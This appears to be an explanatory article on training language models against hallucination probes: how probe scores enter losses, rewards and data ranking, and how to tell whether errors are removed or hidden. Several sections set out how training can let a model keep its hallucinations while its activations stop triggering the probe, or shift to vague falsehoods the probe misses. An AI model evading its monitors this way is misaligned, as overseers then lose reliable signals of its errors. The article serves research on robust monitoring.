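# Training language models against hallucination probes: are errors removed, or is their internal signal hidden?

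## What a hallucination probe reads and why one would train on it

A large language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and it can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents as fact something the evidence does not support, such as an invented court case, a nonexistent paper or a wrong date of birth. Usage varies. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) cites a survey that counted 31 ways of framing the concept, and itself applies the word to every kind of model error.

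A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations as it writes and estimates whether the current claim lacks support. Developers can show the probe's score to users or stop an answer when the score gets too high. They can also use the score to train the model to produce output that the probe flags less often. It is unclear whether this makes the model more accurate, because the probe detects a signal that correlates with errors, and training could lower the score without reducing the errors.

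### From activations to a score

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the list has 8,192 entries. Call it h. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and an offset b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

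A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h extends along it. Fitting the probe means using labelled examples to choose w and b, without changing the language model.

Suppose a probe scores ten claims. The four hallucinated claims score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six supported claims score 0.7, 0.55, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags five claims, three of them hallucinated. Recall is therefore 75% (three of four hallucinations) and precision is 60% (three of five flags). The other two flagged claims are supported, so the false positive rate is 33% (two of six supported claims). All three figures depend on the threshold. AUROC, which does not, is the probability that a random hallucinated claim scores higher than a random supported claim.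 The hallucinated claim scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs here, so AUROC is 0.875. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, means that about 70% of claims scoring around 0.7 are hallucinated, for example. The five flagged claims average 0.71, but only 60% of them are hallucinated, so this probe's scores are a little high. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.875, but the probe would flag nothing at the old threshold. A good AUROC alone therefore does not make the raw score a sensible basis for a reward.

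### Detecting invented entities in long answers

Much of the earlier work on probes dealt with short trivia answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) studies long answers, where true and invented details can appear in the same paragraph. It focuses on entities, which are names, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity has clear boundaries in the text, whereas a checker has to extract and reword a claim before looking it up.

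Obeso and colleagues collected answers to fact-seeking prompts from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280, and LongFact++, their own set, which is about ten times as large and adds biographies, landmark court cases and requests for references. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with access to web search, picked out the entities in the answers, looked for evidence and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two as hallucinated. The labels are decent but noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a test with 904 planted errors, the pipeline caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

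The probe reads the activations of every token at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Labels cover whole entities, though, and in a phrase such as "born in 2002" perhaps only the final digits are wrong. The loss that Obeso and colleagues minimise when fitting the probe handles this with two terms:

L = (1 − ω) · Σ over tokens of α · BCE(y, p) + ω · Σ over entities of BCE(y, highest p within the entity)

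BCE is binary cross-entropy, the penalty −log p for a hallucinated item and −log(1 − p) for a supported one. The token term gives feedback on every token, weighted by α = 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. To minimize the entity term, the probe needs to score only one token high in a hallucinated entity, but must score every token low in a supported one. During fitting, ω rises from 0 to 1, shifting the emphasis from the token term to the entity term.

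Three measures of the model's uncertainty serve as comparisons. Perplexity is high when the model gave its chosen token a low probability, and token entropy is high when it spread probability over many possible next tokens. Semantic entropy groups ten sampled continuations by meaning and measures the spread across the groups. The table below gives the AUROC values for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is for a variant that trains the probe together with small added weights inside the model (LoRA adapters).

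| Test set | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical, not in training) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (not in training) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Linear probes on three further models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B) scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on LongFact. The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, plain token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, 0.94 to 0.92.

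A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that falsely flags 10% of supported entities, the linear probe on the 70B model catches about 65% of the hallucinated ones in LongFact. About 62% of its flags are then correct if one entity in five is hallucinated, but only about 25% if one in twenty is. As training makes hallucinations rarer, a growing share of the probe's flags therefore falls on supported entities.

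### What the error signal represents

These results show that something in the activations varies with hallucination. It might be a representation of the claim as false, a signal of unfamiliarity with the subject, or a surface feature of the text that happens to accompany errors. Training against the probe acts on whichever of these the probe detects.

The case that probes read knowledge rests largely on Orgad and colleagues, who probed four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets. They found the signal strongest at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B-instruct, a probe scored 0.85 at those tokens and 0.71 at the last token. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some classes of question, and the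 gains were largest where the model's written answers showed no preference for the right one. So the activations carried information about correctness that the model's answers did not reflect. Obeso and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked models whether one of the models' own sentences contained a hallucination. On long answers the replies scored only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning the models for the task barely helped.

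However, truth probes mostly fail to transfer from one task to another, as they should if they read a single sense of truth. When Orgad and colleagues moved probes between datasets, the probes rarely did better than the model's output probabilities, except between tasks that need similar skills. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested transfer to citations on the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3. A probe trained on true and false general statements scored 0.947 on statements of the same kind, but 0.434, no better than chance, at telling fabricated citations from real ones. A probe trained on citations from other questions scored 0.886, so the activations did carry a signal of fabrication that the general truth probe missed.

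Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something it has stored about the subject. They had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 short factual prompts. To sort the wrong answers by mechanism, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed an error as associative if the change was large, as when the model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, and as unlinked to the subject if it was small, as when the model gives a plausible city for an obscure person. On Llama, probes separated unlinked errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but associative errors with only 0.58 to 0.69. The subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views without access to the model, gave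 0.87 for unlinked errors and 0.48 for associative ones.

Some of that contrast arises because Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by the model's reliance on the subject, but independent evidence points the same way. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses questions that combine two facts about scientists, and Llama-3.1-8B often gets these wrong even when it can supply each fact alone. On questions where the model demonstrably knew both facts, three detectors based on hidden states scored only 0.57, 0.67 and 0.73. In these errors the model mishandles facts it knows, often while sounding confident, so there is little unfamiliarity to detect.

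Unfamiliarity would also explain why a probe can work on a model other than the one that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues ran detectors built on one model over the answers of another and lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Larger models made better detectors, and all the detectors did better on text from smaller models. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which tests whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document, likewise reports a loss of roughly 0.02 when the probe reads a model other than the writer. The signal therefore cannot consist only of information about errors that is internal to the model that wrote the text. The labels used by Obeso and colleagues also partly reflect obscurity, because a real entity counts as hallucinated if the web search found too little about it.

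A probe may detect only surface features of the text that correlate with hallucination. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) showed that on HaluEval, a popular benchmark that places the right and wrong answers in the prompt, a crude measure of word overlap reaches 0.98 without using any model's internals. A probe with the same score there may have learned nothing about hallucination. On HaluBench, where models answered freely, two supervised probes still reached 0.91, but on RAGTruth, where answers were also freely written, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

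That last result conflicts with *Grounding Probes*, which reports 0.894 on RAGTruth. Answer length alone scores 0.664 there, but the probe still scores 0.881 when compared only on answers of similar length. The amount of data may explain the disagreement: Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 examples and set a fifth aside for testing, while *Grounding Probes* fits on the benchmark's own training split. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's preprint also still contains placeholder references, so its null result deserves some caution. Neither result rules out that probes rely on a correlate subtler than length. As *Grounding Probes* points out, the training and test data follow the same annotation convention, so a probe could score well by tracking that convention.

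For invented names, dates and citations, unfamiliarity seems to be the best single explanation, but it is incomplete. The probes of Obeso and colleagues reach 0.86 on mathematics problems, which involve no obscure subject, and the answer-picking experiment of Orgad and colleagues compares answers to the same question.

### Errors from ignorance and errors from incentives

A model may hallucinate because it lacks a fact, but also because training has rewarded it for answering anyway. According to Naboulsi's summary, Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that standard training and evaluation reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess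 averages −0.8 points.

Fabricated citations are a natural place to look for this effect, since they look as good as real ones to a rater who does not check them. Naboulsi put 900 questions from law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken at successive stages of training from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished assistant. On questions about real but little-cited work, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% at the last stage. Most of the rise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any reinforcement learning.

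The prompt also mattered. Asking for citations raised the rate in post-trained models from 34% to 74%, while asking only for an equally long answer raised it much less. Telling models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. The evidence for a reward effect is still indirect, because Naboulsi, the sole author, never varied the reward during training and accepts that instruction-following could produce the same pattern. Base models hardly cite at all, so their low rate does not show greater care. The study's main registered prediction, that fabrication would grow fastest on little-cited work, also failed.

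The two causes call for different remedies, but they can act together when a model lacks a fact and has learned to guess. If its activations mark the subject as unfamiliar, the model can easily stay honest by omitting the detail or stating that it lacks the answer. Cheang and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3-8B to refuse. When trained on errors with no link to the subject, it refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on errors of association, it refused only 33% of new ones. A model that processes false associations the same way as facts has no internal cue for when to withhold an answer, so it needs better knowledge or an outside check.

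### Why developers want the score in training

Outside checks are expensive. The web-search labelling of Obeso and colleagues cost about $0.70 and took 45 seconds per answer. Labelling their 22,000 long training answers would cost a developer roughly $15,000, but this is a one-time cost. Reinforcement learning requires checking every new answer the model samples. Checking 100,000 answers would cost $70,000 and take 1,250 hours in total, though requests could run in parallel. A linear probe needs only one weighted sum per token, using activations the model has already computed. It can also score each entity separately, so training can target an invented date and leave the rest of the answer alone.

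Using the probe only as a monitor can block correct answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Obeso and colleagues used one of their LoRA probes to stop Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token scored above 0.5. Accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Correct answers dropped from about 21% of all questions to about 10%. A monitor can only withhold the model's output, and developers would rather have a model that hallucinates less in the first place.

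Training against the probe can end in three ways. Suppose a model writes that a little-known chemist was born in 1931, with no basis for the year, and the probe flags the claim.

- **Errors removed.** The model gives the right year, omits it or states that it does not know. Fewer of its claims lack support, and the score falls for that reason.
- **Probe gaming.** The unsupported year stays, but the wording or form of the answer changes. The model might spell the year out in words or move it into a table, where a probe fitted on digits in ordinary prose gives it a low score. Accuracy has not improved.
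- **Obfuscation.** The model writes the same invented year as often as before, but its activations have changed, so that w · h + b comes out low and the probe no longer detects the error.

The probe flags less in all of these cases, and a single training run can produce a mixture of them. Errors the probe missed from the start, such as a confident false association about a famous person, may persist because its score provides little training signal to correct them.

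## How a probe's score changes the model's weights

Whether training removes errors, rewords them or hides their internal signal depends largely on how the probe's score influences the model's weights (θ in the formulas below). A developer can minimise the score directly as a loss, or use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, running the probe on either the model in training or a frozen copy. A developer can also use the score to sort the training data beforehand or to pick the best of several finished models. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which itself deals with harmful and dishonest answers, researchers have used probe scores as a loss against toxicity, as a reward against sycophancy, deception and hallucination, and as labels for preference data. The same probe can be used in all of these methods, but they differ in whether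 an update can lower the score without changing the text.

### The score as a loss

A loss is a number that training makes smaller. Its gradient, written ∇, lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and each training step moves all the weights a little way against it. To train on a probe in this way, a developer takes an answer y, runs the model over it and reads the activations h at the probe's layer. These depend on both the text and the weights, so h = h(y, θ). Take the probe's raw sum z = w · h + b as the loss, and hold the probe and the text fixed. The chain rule gives

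∇z = Mᵀw

where M is the matrix of derivatives ∂h/∂θ, which records how strongly each activation responds to each weight. A step of size η changes the weights by −η Mᵀw. To a first approximation the activations then move by −η M Mᵀw, and the score changes by

Δz = w · Δh = −η ‖Mᵀw‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the score falls unless no weight can influence it. The calculation treats the answer's text as constant, so the score falls while any invented date in the answer stays the same. Passing z through σ, or using the penalty −log(1 − p), multiplies the gradient by a positive number and doesn't change its direction.

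The model may well write something different next time, because its later layers compute the next-token probabilities from h. The case for this route is that if the activations the probe reads also influence what the model writes, changing them should change its behaviour. But no term in the derivation favours accurate text over inaccurate text.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a slightly more elaborate loss. With a single probe it is

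L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

The first part, a hinge loss, reaches zero once z drops to −1, so lowering the score further does not reduce the loss. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The paper computes it on ordinary, harmless exchanges to protect the model's general abilities. Computing it on the same factual answers that the probe scores would increase the incentive to obfuscate, because the loss would then penalise changes in wording but not changes in the activations behind the same wording.

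A model's activations can change substantially while its output stays nearly the same. Obeso and colleagues measured this when they trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B to make hallucinations easier to detect, the opposite of hiding them from a probe. With a KL penalty, training raised the AUROC on LongFact from 0.85 to 0.89, while the KL divergence from the original model's output was only 0.0046. Erasing a signal may be harder than strengthening it, however.

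### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a model has only two activations, h₁ and h₂. Every supported claim is at (0, 0) and every hallucinated claim is at (2, 2). Either activation alone separates the two groups, but the probe uses only h₁, with score z = h₁ − 1, so hallucinated claims get z = 1 and supported claims get z = −1.

The hinge loss max(0, 1 + z) now equals h₁ wherever h₁ is positive, and its gradient with respect to the activations there is (1, 0). The loss is 2 for a hallucinated claim and 0 for a supported one. If training could move the activations directly, in steps of 0.5, a hallucinated claim's activations would move from (2, 2) through (1.5, 2), (1, 2) and (0.5, 2) to (0, 2), where the loss is zero and training would stop. A supported claim's activations would not move, because its loss is already zero.

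| | Supported claims | Hallucinated, before training | Hallucinated, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (h₁, h₂) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Old probe's score, σ(h₁ − 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Fresh probe's score, σ(h₂ − 1) | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The old probe's AUROC has dropped from 1.0 to 0.5, but a fresh probe fitted to the new activations uses the second coordinate and scores 1.0. The model still makes every error it made before, though a developer watching only the training loss would see complete success.

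Real training is more complicated because a step changes the weights, not the activations directly. All claims share those weights, so the activations move along M Mᵀw, which may not point in the same direction as w. A step could therefore also change the second coordinate or shift the activations for supported claims. But with thousands of coordinates, the error signal could probably survive in many directions that a single probe does not measure.

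One response is to use several probes at once and penalise each one's score. Adding a second probe with z = h₂ − 1 to the example gives the point (0, 2) a loss of 2, so moving there no longer avoids the penalty. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses up to 16 probes at a layer in this way.

Another response is to keep refitting the probe as the model changes. In the example, a refitted probe would read the second coordinate, and the next steps would push the hallucinated claims on toward (0, 0). Labelled answers keep their labels, so the developer can run the current model over the old answers and fit the probe to the new activations without any new fact-checking. In the paper's experiments on harmful requests, the loss against frozen probes went to zero while the harmful behaviour stayed, whereas continual refitting reduced it. The two-dimensional picture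 shows why a frozen probe fails, but not why refitting should change behaviour. A model could in principle keep its errors and push both groups onto the same point, or carry the distinction in a layer that no probe reads. Refitting makes the signal harder to hide, and at some stage writing a different answer may become the easier change.

### The score as a reward

In reinforcement learning the model, now called the policy, writes an answer y with probability π(y), and a reward r says how good the answer was. Training tries to raise the average reward J. If the probe runs on the policy's own activations, the weights affect J in two ways. They determine which answers the policy writes, and they determine the activations, and so the reward, that go with each answer:

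J = E[r(y, θ)] = Σ π(y) r(y, θ), summed over all possible answers

The product rule splits the gradient accordingly:

∇J = Σ r(y, θ) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇r(y, θ)

Since ∇π = π ∇log π, both sums are averages over the policy's own answers:

∇J = E[r ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y, θ)]

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) derive this form in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* for any average whose parameters appear in both the probabilities and the quantity being averaged. We call E[r ∇log π(y)] the text term because it changes how likely each answer is. We call E[∇r(y, θ)] the activation term because it holds the answers fixed and changes the reward each one earns. With r = −z, the activation term is −E[Mᵀw], and moving the weights in its direction is the same as gradient descent on the probe loss. The loss route described above uses only the activation term, even when the developer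 samples new answers at every step.

Standard policy gradients use only the text term. The software samples an answer, records its reward as a plain number and multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability by that number. This kind of estimator needs only the reward's final value (*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, 2019), so it works with rewards that can't be differentiated, such as human ratings. The usual justification for dropping the other term is that the reward does not depend directly on the weights. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) gives this justification for REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method.

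That justification fails for a probe on the policy's own activations, because the reward then depends on the weights. The standard update therefore omits part of the gradient of J, the activation term, which would lower the probe's score on unchanged text. Omitting this term is safer here, but it is easy to include by accident. Under the general rules of Schulman and colleagues, it belongs in the gradient whenever a differentiable path leads from the weights to the reward. A developer has to cut that path by treating the score as a constant.

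### One batch of four answers

Suppose a user asks when and where a little-known chemist was born, and the policy writes four answers. Each answer's reward is minus the probe's score. The average reward over the batch is −0.5. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the advantage, which multiplies the gradient.

| Answer | Probe score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In Leeds, in 1931" (invented) | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
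| "In 1928" (invented) | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| "In England, but I don't know the year" (true) | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Without the subtraction, every reward would be negative, and each answer would become less likely whenever the policy sampled it. Subtracting a constant baseline b does not bias the gradient, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes. The extra term is b · E[∇log π(y)], which equals b · ∇Σπ(y), and this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline makes the updates less noisy.

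Suppose these are the only possible answers and each starts with a probability of 25%. The model computes these probabilities from logits, and one update to the logits with a step size of 1 changes the probabilities to about 22.5%, 23.1%, 26.8% and 27.5%. The invented dates become less likely and the honest answers more likely, as the developer intended.

Suppose the model had answered "Abroad, long before the family settled in the country" instead of "I don't know", and that this answer is false but the probe scores it 0.1 because it contains no name or date. The reward is again −0.1, the average −0.5 and the advantage +0.4. The update uses one number per answer, and that number is the same for both replies, so the probability of the vague falsehood rises to 27.5%, just as the honest reply's did. It gains more than the true answer that scored 0.2.

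Such a sentence could plausibly get a low score. Obeso and colleagues label every token outside a marked entity 0 when fitting their probes, whatever the sentence asserts, so fitting lowers the scores of vague prose. The probes still offer some protection, because the labelling sometimes marks a whole false phrase, such as an invented statement about where somebody lived, and the probes sometimes detect these too. But a policy samples many phrasings over a training run, and each update makes the low-scoring ones more likely.

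Poor calibration carries over directly into the updates: halving every score in the batch would halve every advantage.

A probe also produces a score for each token, and the developer has to combine these into one reward. This gives the model more ways to lower its score without improving accuracy. Suppose a 50-token answer contains an invented date whose two tokens score 0.9, while all the others score 0. The average is 0.036. Adding 50 filler tokens that score 0 cuts it to 0.018, but the date is still wrong. Using the highest token score removes the benefit of padding, but an answer with one invented date gets the same penalty as an answer with ten. Summing the scores penalises every error, but it also favours short answers with few claims.

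### Reading the answer with a frozen copy

The activation term disappears altogether if the probe never reads the policy. After the policy has written an answer, a developer can run the original model over the finished text and apply the probe to the original's activations. Training leaves this copy's weights alone, so the reward for a given text does not depend on θ at all:

r = r(y), ∇r(y) = 0, and therefore ∇J = E[r ∇log π(y)]

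The standard policy gradient is now the full gradient. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to train a model to correct its own hallucinations. Their employer, the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an online summary, also titled *Features as Rewards*, that the trained model therefore learns to write tokens that score well and does not learn activations that fool the probe. That describes the gradient correctly, but tokens that score well may still be false. The vague answer about the chemist would earn the same reward whether the probe read a frozen copy or the policy itself.

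Standard policy gradients already omit the activation term, but a frozen copy still helps over the course of training. Within one update, all the sampled answers come from the same weights, so their scores can differ only because their texts differ. Between updates the weights change, and the policy's activations on a given text can change with them. Suppose that, for some unrelated reason, the activations for hallucinated claims in the two-dimensional example drift from (2, 2) to (0, 2). A probe on the policy's own activations would then score both hallucinated and supported claims at 0.27. The penalty for hallucinating would be gone, and nothing in the reward would restore it. A frozen copy would score the same hallucinated answer at 0.73 throughout training.

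The copy takes up memory and requires an extra pass over every answer. It also has to recognise errors in text that it did not write. Obeso and colleagues saw only small losses when they moved detectors between models, which is encouraging, although none of those models had trained against the detector. The copy also learns nothing new during training. If the policy picks up a true fact about an obscure chemist, the copy may still treat the claim as unfamiliar, and the reward would then punish a correct answer. Similarly, detectors do worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest this is because a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise a correct claim.

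### Side effects and low-scoring text

Even without the activation term, reinforcement learning changes activations, because the weights that set the probabilities of words also set the activations. The derivation for the loss shows by how much. If the policy writes an answer y with advantage A, the update changes the weights by η A ∇log π(y). On some other, fixed text, the probe's raw score on the policy then changes by approximately

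Δz = η A (Mᵀw) · ∇log π(y)

with M taken at that fixed text. This is zero only if the weight changes that make y more likely happen to be perpendicular to those that move the score. In general they will not be. The sign can go either way, since nothing in the update aims at the score of unchanged text, but a drift that hides errors is possible, and it can happen in training that involves no probe at all.

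The drift also need not be random. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026), a study of how models reason, computes the policy gradient with respect to a hidden activation instead of the weights. This gradient measures how a small change in the activation would alter the expected reward by changing what the policy writes. Reward therefore favours some activations over others because of the text they lead to. If h₁ in the two-dimensional example also governs how assertive the model sounds, and hedged answers earn higher rewards, training will lower h₁ in general, including when the model still invents facts. The old probe then flags less because the tone has changed. A frozen copy prevents this drift from affecting the reward, but the policy still drifts, and a developer may want to run the same probe on it as a monitor after release.

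The larger remaining problem is that training also rewards text that merely happens to score low on the probe. Policy gradients can reinforce only the answers a model samples. A model that already says "I don't know" in one answer out of ten can quickly learn to say it more. If it almost never admits ignorance but often writes vaguely, training will mostly reinforce vague answers. Developers can add other conditions to the reward. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score, which in their setup is high for a good correction, by ratings of the text's legibility and relevance. An unreadable answer therefore gets little reward, however well it scores on the probe. A fluent, relevant falsehood would still rate well on legibility and relevance, so only the probe could lower its reward.

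### Filtering and ranking training data

A developer can also apply the probe before training begins. The simplest way is to sample many answers, discard those the probe scores above a threshold and train the model to imitate the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, this would remove the two invented dates from the batch about the chemist. Imitation raises the log-probability of every remaining answer with equal weight, so the first update matches a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for each answer kept and 0 for each answer dropped. If the vague falsehood is in the batch, it stays in the training set and the model learns to imitate it.

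Ranking uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for learning from such pairs, the model learns to favour the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻ by minimising

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π₀ is the original model and β sets how strongly the loss holds the policy to it. The probe's score does not appear in the formula. It only decides which of the two answers counts as preferred, so no gradient can flow through the probe. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, tried both a probe loss and DPO on probe-ranked pairs, and to their surprise the DPO version preserved the probe's accuracy better than training on a classifier did.

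Only the order of the two scores in a pair affects the label. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 yield the same label as scores of 0.52 and 0.48, so poor calibration does no harm, but every ranking error produces a wrong label. With an AUROC of 0.875, one in eight pairs of a supported and a hallucinated claim gets the wrong label, and DPO then trains the model toward the hallucination. When both answers are hallucinated, the label records only which one scored lower, not which is more accurate, and the model learns whatever features caused the difference in scores.

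Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, reworded one test example by hand to see what affected the output of the lie detector they used in preference learning. The output depended strongly on whether the response was true. It also depended somewhat on incidental features of the text, enough for them to construct an adversarial example. They call the analysis subjective, and it covers only one example, but a training set with thousands of pairs gives a model far more chances to pick up such features.

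A fixed dataset limits the damage because the model can learn low-scoring habits already in the data, but is not rewarded for new ones that emerge during training. This limit weakens if the developer repeatedly samples from the newly trained model, scores its answers and trains it again. With enough rounds, filtering and ranking come to resemble reinforcement learning.

### Choosing among finished models

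A probe can affect which weights reach users even if it plays no part in training. A developer trains several models, or saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at intervals) during one run, and keeps the one whose answers the probe flags least. The developer uses the score only to choose among sets of weights, not to adjust them.

An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that this kind of selection is far safer than training on a detector. Its example concerns AI systems with unintended goals, but the arithmetic is general. Suppose that only 10 of 100 training recipes produce a good model, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Then 9 good and 9 bad models pass, so a developer who tries recipes at random until a model passes has a 50% chance of getting a good one. Suppose instead that the developer trains against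 the test, and that every bad model that fails has weights close to those of a bad model that passes. Training will then probably change the bad models just enough to pass, and the chance of getting a good one will stay near 10%.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. By the post's own account, the 10% is a judgement about where training would lead. That judgement fits the loss route, where the move from (2, 2) to (0, 2) is such a nudge. It fits less well when the reward comes from a frozen copy, because that update has no term for changing activations while the text stays the same, although a small change of wording could have the same effect.

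Selection also has limits. If only 1% of training recipes produce good models, and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. One commenter adds that recipes probably succeed or fail together, so there may be few real differences to select between. The post also acknowledges that developers rarely choose at random. They use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, which can lead to overfitting to the test. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects a strict division between measures for training and measures for validation. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for good behaviour, and that some proxies are more useful in training while others are more useful when kept for validation.

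A hallucination probe's scores can also mislead a developer who is choosing between checkpoints. Within one update of reinforcement learning, all the answers come from the same weights, but checkpoints have different weights, and a probe that reads each checkpoint's own activations may work better on one than on another. Suppose checkpoint A hallucinates 20 claims in 100. The probe catches 65% of them and falsely flags 10% of the supported claims, which makes 13 + 8 = 21 flags. Checkpoint B hallucinates 25 claims in 100, but its activations have drifted and the probe catches only 40% of them. That makes 10 + 7.5 = 17.5 flags, so the developer picks B because it has fewer flags, although it is less accurate. Running the probe on one frozen copy of the model over both sets of answers would correct this, provided that it catches 65% of the errors in each. A would still have 21 flags, and B would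 have about 24. If B had instead learned to phrase its errors more vaguely, the probe would miss them on the frozen copy as well.

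## How to tell removed errors from a hidden signal

The developer who picked the less accurate checkpoint had only the probe's flags to judge by. Training against a probe creates the same problem, because a drop in the share of flagged claims from 20% to 5% could come from fewer errors, probe gaming or obfuscation.

The number of flagged answers can also fall because the activations for good and bad answers shift together. In the frozen-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the activations for harmful and benign answers all moved in the direction that lowers the probe's score. The harmful answers then scored below the fixed threshold, so the probe stopped flagging them, but they were still easy to separate from the benign ones.

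### Six tests

The most direct check is to give the original and the trained model the same new prompts and compare their claims with outside evidence, without using the probe. Obeso and colleagues use web search to check claims. Ideally, the person checking doesn't know which model wrote each answer. The count should include supported claims as well as errors, because a model that writes half as much at the same error rate also makes half as many errors. It should also include vague claims, because training may have favoured falsehoods that contain no names, dates or other entities, and a checker that looks up only entities would miss them.

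The checker's own mistakes shrink the apparent improvement. If it catches a share s of the real errors and wrongly flags a share f of the supported claims, a true error rate r appears as

m = s·r + f·(1 − r)

In their test with planted errors, Obeso and colleagues found s = 0.806 and f = 0.158. At those values, when the true rate halves from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls by less than a quarter, from 28.8% to 22.3%. The developer can calculate the true rate as r = (m − f)/(s − f), provided that the checker errs equally often on both models' answers.

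In the next measurement, both models read the same saved answers and the old probe scores their activations, so any difference must come from the changed weights. The AUROC and recall at the old threshold are both useful here, because together they help show whether a new threshold would fix the probe. If the scores shift uniformly, recall drops sharply but the AUROC stays the same, and a new threshold fixes the probe. In the previous section's two-dimensional example, the AUROC fell to 0.5, so changing the threshold would not help.

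The developer can also run the original model over the trained model's new answers. Suppose the probe catches 65% of the original model's hallucinations from that model's activations. On the trained model's hallucinations, it catches 50% from the original model's activations and 30% from the trained model's. The changed text then accounts for 15 points of the drop in recall, and the changed activations account for 20.

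A held-out probe, which never influences training, shows whether the model has evaded one direction or something broader, but only if it differs enough from the training probe. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared probes for different kinds of truth using a version of cosine similarity that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. This measure predicted almost perfectly how well a probe for one kind of truth would do on another (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). Two hallucination probes that are very similar by this measure will probably fail together. But a probe that is too different may not have worked even on the original model, so a developer should check this first. Ying and colleagues' factual probes, for example, scored only about 0.55 on answers in which the model had given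 in to a user's stated opinion.

To build a fresh probe, the developer labels the trained model's new answers and fits a classifier to the model's activations on them. If the old probe fails on these answers and the fresh one succeeds, the signal has moved but still exists.

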